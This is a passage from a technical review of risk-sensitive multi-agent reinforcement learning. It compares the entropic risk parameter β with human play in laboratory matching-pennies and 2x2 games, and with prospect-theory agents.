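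Ganguly and colleagues want a pair to keep its high-reward arrangement when one partner becomes erratic, while Qu and colleagues want agents that can work with strangers. An agent can become robust to strangers by relying on them less, as the agents that hunted hare did in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. SRPO's results in the kitchen are more encouraging because its agents also got higher rewards with familiar partners.

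*Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) simulates agents that choose how much to interact with a community of competitors. The agents follow prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains, so their settings have no equivalent β. The more loss-averse agents chose the conservative action more often and became more isolated. Withdrawing is the safe action in this game, as hunting hare is in the stag hunt.

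### Varying β from negative to positive

Separating the effect of β from that of the game requires varying β across both signs while keeping everything else fixed. Noorani and Baras did this in their repeated stag hunt, and stag hunting became more common as β rose.

Ganguly and colleagues report another such sweep, also in a stag hunt, over 200 episodes. They tested risk-neutral agents, two levels of risk aversion (k = 1 and 2) and one risk-seeking setting (k = −1), each with partner noise of 0, 20 and 40 per cent. At the highest noise level, the risk-averse agents ended up hunting stag about half the time, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90 per cent. This is evidence that risk aversion hurts in the stag hunt, but it does not show that risk-seeking helps, because the risk-neutral agents also cooperated.

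The sweep is harder to use because the paper calls k = 1 "risk-seeking" in the main experiment, where those agents cooperate, and "risk-averse" in the sweep, where they stop cooperating. The two results are consistent if k damps the updates in the main experiment and penalises variable returns in the sweep. The paper presents the sweep as a test of its claim about returns, which supports this reading, but it never says that k's role changes. Even on this reading, k measures aversion to the standard deviation, so its values cannot be converted exactly into β.

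Both sweeps use stag hunts, where cooperation is the risky action. Qu and colleagues varied β in games where effort is the safer action, but only tried values of 0 and below. A sweep of the contribution game would test the calculation directly, since risk-seeking learners should contribute less there than risk-neutral ones.

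## Experiments with human players

Mazumdar and colleagues justify risk-averse, error-prone agents partly on the grounds that people show both traits in laboratory experiments. If a single β describes a person, an estimate of β from one game should predict how that person plays another. The data closest to a test of this come from versions of matching pennies, where the only Nash equilibrium is mixed.

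### A safe side and a risky side

Goeree and colleagues ran a game with 68 students in six sessions. Each student kept one role for ten rounds and met randomly drawn opponents. The payoffs were in cents, with row's first:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row plays down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and left are the safe actions and pay 160 or 200, while down and right pay 370 or 10. In the risk-neutral Nash equilibrium, the row player plays up 53 per cent of the time and the column player plays right 53 per cent of the time. The students played up 47 per cent of the time and right 35 per cent. Left was more common than right in all six sessions, which would have a probability of 1 in 64 if column players chose by tossing a coin.

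Random mistakes by risk-neutral players cannot explain this. Assume such players choose the better action more often than the worse one, but not always. If column played right less than half the time, down would pay row more than up, so row would play up less than half the time. Right would then pay column more than left, so column would play right more than half the time, which is a contradiction.

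Goeree and colleagues therefore added risk aversion to the noisy choice model. Their utility function is x^(1−r), a power function and not the exponential one behind entropic risk. At r = 0 the player is risk-neutral, and r = 0.5 gives square-root utility. The best fit has r = 0.44, with a standard error of 0.07:

| | Row plays up | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 47% | 35% |
| Risk-neutral, no mistakes | 53% | 53% |
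| Risk-neutral, with mistakes | depends on the noise | at least 50% |
| r = 0.44, no mistakes | 37% | 37% |
| r = 0.44, with mistakes | 47% | 35% |

The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed choices. The fitted model scores −455.8. Noise alone can never reduce the probability of choosing right to less than 50 per cent, so the risk-neutral version scores at best about −471, the same as tossing coins. The model with risk aversion makes the data more than five million times as probable, but this figure treats every choice as independent, which overstates the evidence because each student made ten choices.

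The near-perfect match in the last row is weak evidence for the model, because its two free parameters are fitted to only two frequencies from the game. Better evidence comes from a separate task, in which the same subject pool made ten choices between a safe lottery (200 or 160 cents) and a risky one (370 or 10), with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10 to 100 per cent. These choices give r = 0.31, with a standard error of 0.03. With this estimate, the model predicts play in the game close to what the students did.

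### The player's own payoff

Goeree and colleagues also reanalysed experiments by Jack Ochs and by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. These used the kind of matching pennies analysed earlier, where row can win a large prize at (up, left) and a small one at (down, right). In the McKelvey experiment, row players chose up 64 per cent of the time when the large prize was 90 cents and 55 per cent when it was 40 cents, though only two sessions used the 40-cent prize. Risk aversion alone can't explain the difference, because row's equilibrium probability of playing up is one half at every β and every size of prize. Noisy choice alone predicts a difference, but overstates how strongly players respond to the large prize.

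The combined model gives r = 0.42 for Ochs's games and 0.43 for McKelvey's, almost the same as the 0.44 above. This agreement is the best evidence that r measures something stable about people, though it may not all be risk aversion. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, each adding to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who maximises expected utility should then care only about the expected number of tickets, whatever their attitude to money. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to make people risk-neutral. But r may instead partly measure a tendency to undervalue large numbers, which would appear with both tickets and money.

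### From r to β

A power function and an exponential function can fit any one of these games equally well, but they disagree about what happens when the stakes change. Multiplying every payoff by four leaves a power-utility player's preferences unchanged, while for an entropic agent it has the same effect as multiplying β by four. The values of β that reproduce the estimated risk aversion are:

| Game | Row's payoffs | Estimated r | Equivalent β, per dollar |
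|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey, games A and B | $0.90, $0.10 or nothing | 0.43 | −3.1 |
| McKelvey, game C | $3.60, $0.40 or nothing | 0.43 | −0.78 |
| Safe and risky sides | $0.10 to $3.70 | 0.44 | −0.33 |

Games B and C differ only in row's payoffs, so they test whether β carries over from one game to the other. Column played left about a quarter of the time in both, and row played up 63 per cent of the time in game B and 59 per cent in game C. On the exponential scale, an agent with β = −3.1 would value the $3.60 prize in game C only 1.4 times as much as the $0.40 prize. Because column played left so rarely, down would be clearly better for this agent, and even an error-prone one would choose it more than half the time. A β closer to 0 avoids this conflict with the data, but it makes players nearly risk-neutral in the small-stakes games, where a model with noise alone predicts too strong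 a response.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, multiplied the payoffs of a lottery task by 20, 50 and 90. With real money, people became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, so a constant r isn't quite right either. A fixed β predicts the direction of this change but probably greatly overstates its size. At β = −0.33 per dollar, a coin flip between $2 and $74 is worth only $4.10.

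People also differ in their attitudes to risk. In the lottery choices that Goeree and colleagues collected, about 14 per cent of subjects appeared risk-seeking and 16 per cent close to risk-neutral. An average r or β may therefore describe few of the players, and the results on populations with mixed coefficients suggest that it may not predict the group's behaviour either.

### Thirteen games and the RQE

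*Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (2025), the published version of the 2024 paper by Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, compares the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium with human play in 13 games. One is the game with a safe and a risky side. The other twelve come from *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008). That experiment was much larger, with 54 sessions of 16 students, according to a summary from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

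For each game, Mazumdar and colleagues find parameters that reproduce people's average play to within 1 per cent, and check that these lie in the region where no-regret learning is guaranteed to find the equilibrium. The model has four parameters, a risk coefficient and a noise level for each player, and they are fitted to only two average frequencies per game, so the close fit shows only that the model can accommodate the data. A test would fit the parameters on some games and use them to predict play in the others.

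The matching parameters may also be unrealistic. With entropic risk and the log barrier, the region requires the product of the two players' ε|β| to be at least 1. In the safe-and-risky game, row players chose up slightly less than half the time, which is possible in the model only if row's β is between 0 and about −0.35 per dollar. Row's ε|β| is then at most about 0.22, so column's must be above 4.5, which requires a β of about −4 or lower. Column players would therefore have to be more than ten times as risk-averse as row players in the same sessions. A person with β = −4 would also pick the safe lottery in nine of the ten lottery choices, and only one subject did that.

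Selten and Chmura's data do not single out risk aversion as the explanation either, because several theories without a β also describe these games well. Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium and three other theories. In two of these, the sampling theories, players respond to small samples of past actions or payoffs. In the third, impulse balance, they lean towards the action that would have earned a higher payoff last time. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected some errors and found that Nash equilibrium fitted clearly worse than the other four theories, which fitted about equally well. In a reply with the same main title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg maintained that the two sampling theories do better than quantal response. These results do not rule out risk-averse players.

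### Gains, losses and long shots

Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, provides a more basic objection to β. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more than equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. Entropic risk has no reference point. Adding a constant to every outcome leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so an agent with a fixed β takes the same gambles whether it is rich or poor, and whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

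Suppose someone can take a coin flip for 4 or nothing, or a sure 2. In a second choice, the coin flip loses 4 or nothing, and the alternative is a sure loss of 2. The table gives the sure amount that is as good as each gamble. The last column uses typical prospect-theory curves from *Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games*, by Ghaemi and colleagues:

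| Gamble | Sure alternative | β = −1 | β = 1 | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 4 or nothing | 2 | 0.675 | 3.325 | 1.19 |
| Lose 4 or nothing | −2 | −3.325 | −0.675 | −1.19 |

The agent with β = −1 refuses both gambles, and the one with β = 1 takes both. The prospect-theory agent refuses the first and takes the second, which no agent with a fixed β can do.

Small probabilities cause a similar difficulty. On the same curves, a 1 per cent chance counts as about 4 per cent. This overweighting can explain why a person buys lottery tickets and also pays to avoid unlikely losses. A single β can't produce both behaviours, because an agent with a negative β never values a long shot above its expected payoff, and one with a positive β never pays more than the expected loss for insurance. The dual form of entropic risk does distort probabilities, but according to how good an outcome is,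 not how rare it is.

The matching-pennies data only partly support this objection. Goeree and colleagues replaced risk aversion with probability weighting and fit Ochs's games about as well, but the estimated curve underweights small probabilities, the reverse of what prospect theory predicts. They studied only games with gains and warn against extending their estimates to losses or large prizes. Loss aversion has better support. In other experiments, Brunner and colleagues found that adding it made quantal response and the sampling theories fit better than impulse balance, which has loss aversion built in.

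### Agents built on prospect theory

Ghaemi and colleagues build learning agents on cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory that applies the weights to the chance of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as a given outcome. The value of a state is the prospect-theory value of the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The agent applies this valuation at every step, as in nested entropic risk, and it includes the randomness in the agent's own choice, its neighbours' actions and the transition. To estimate a value, each agent samples possible returns, sorts them, and weights each by its rank.

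In the experiment by Ghaemi and colleagues described earlier, more loss-averse agents involved themselves less with the others. There were four agents and five states, and each agent chose an involvement level of 0, 1 or 2. Level 0 gave a modest reward that did not depend on the others, while higher levels added a gain or loss proportional to the others' average involvement. Ghaemi and colleagues compared risk-neutral agents with agents that weigh losses 2.6 times as heavily as gains, and raised one agent's factor to 3.2 in a further run.

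The experiment includes no human players. It shows that the algorithm produces the intended behaviour, since the researchers expected loss-averse agents to choose level 0 more often. Moving from risk-neutral to prospect-theory agents changes the curvature of utility and the probability weights as well as loss aversion, so only the step from 2.6 to 3.2 isolates loss aversion.

Realism also makes the mathematics harder. The weighting ties the agent's policy to the transition probabilities, so there is no separate action-value function Q to learn. Even a single agent's best policy may be random. The proof that the value estimates converge needs a table with an entry for every state, and can fail with the linear approximations that large problems require. The proof that the agents reach an equilibrium depends on assumptions that Ghaemi and colleagues could not readily verify in their experiment.

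The main defense of entropic risk is that researchers choose it because it gives the exponential Bellman equation, deterministic best responses and equilibria that provably exist. This is a good reason to use it in a paper about algorithms or theorems, but it doesn't support a paper's claim to describe people.

Human data are also missing for games with several steps. The experiments above repeat a one-shot game and pay players for each round or for one picked at random. According to Ghaemi and colleagues, no cognitive research has established whether people apply their risk attitudes at every step or to the total return. Human data therefore can't yet guide the choice between nested entropic risk and the entropic risk of the whole return.

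### Predicting people and designing agents

Researchers must estimate β to predict how people play, and the estimate is useful only if it holds for new games, stakes and players. The evidence supports a model with some risk aversion and some noise at stakes of a few dollars, but it does not support using a β estimated from a game played for cents to predict play for tens of dollars. There is also little evidence about losses.

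The designer of an artificial agent chooses β, which sets the agent's attitude to risk. The relevant evidence for that choice is how well the agent learns and how it plays with others. People's average risk aversion is therefore not a reason to reject a positive β that helps teammates find a better equilibrium, or to give a warehouse robot a negative β.

Ghaemi and colleagues, in their review of risk-sensitive games, describe self-driving cars whose passengers differ in how they weigh safety against punctuality. A car that acts for its passenger needs both an estimate of that passenger's preferences and a model of the human drivers around it. The model of the drivers may need a reference point and probability weights even if the car's own objective is entropic.
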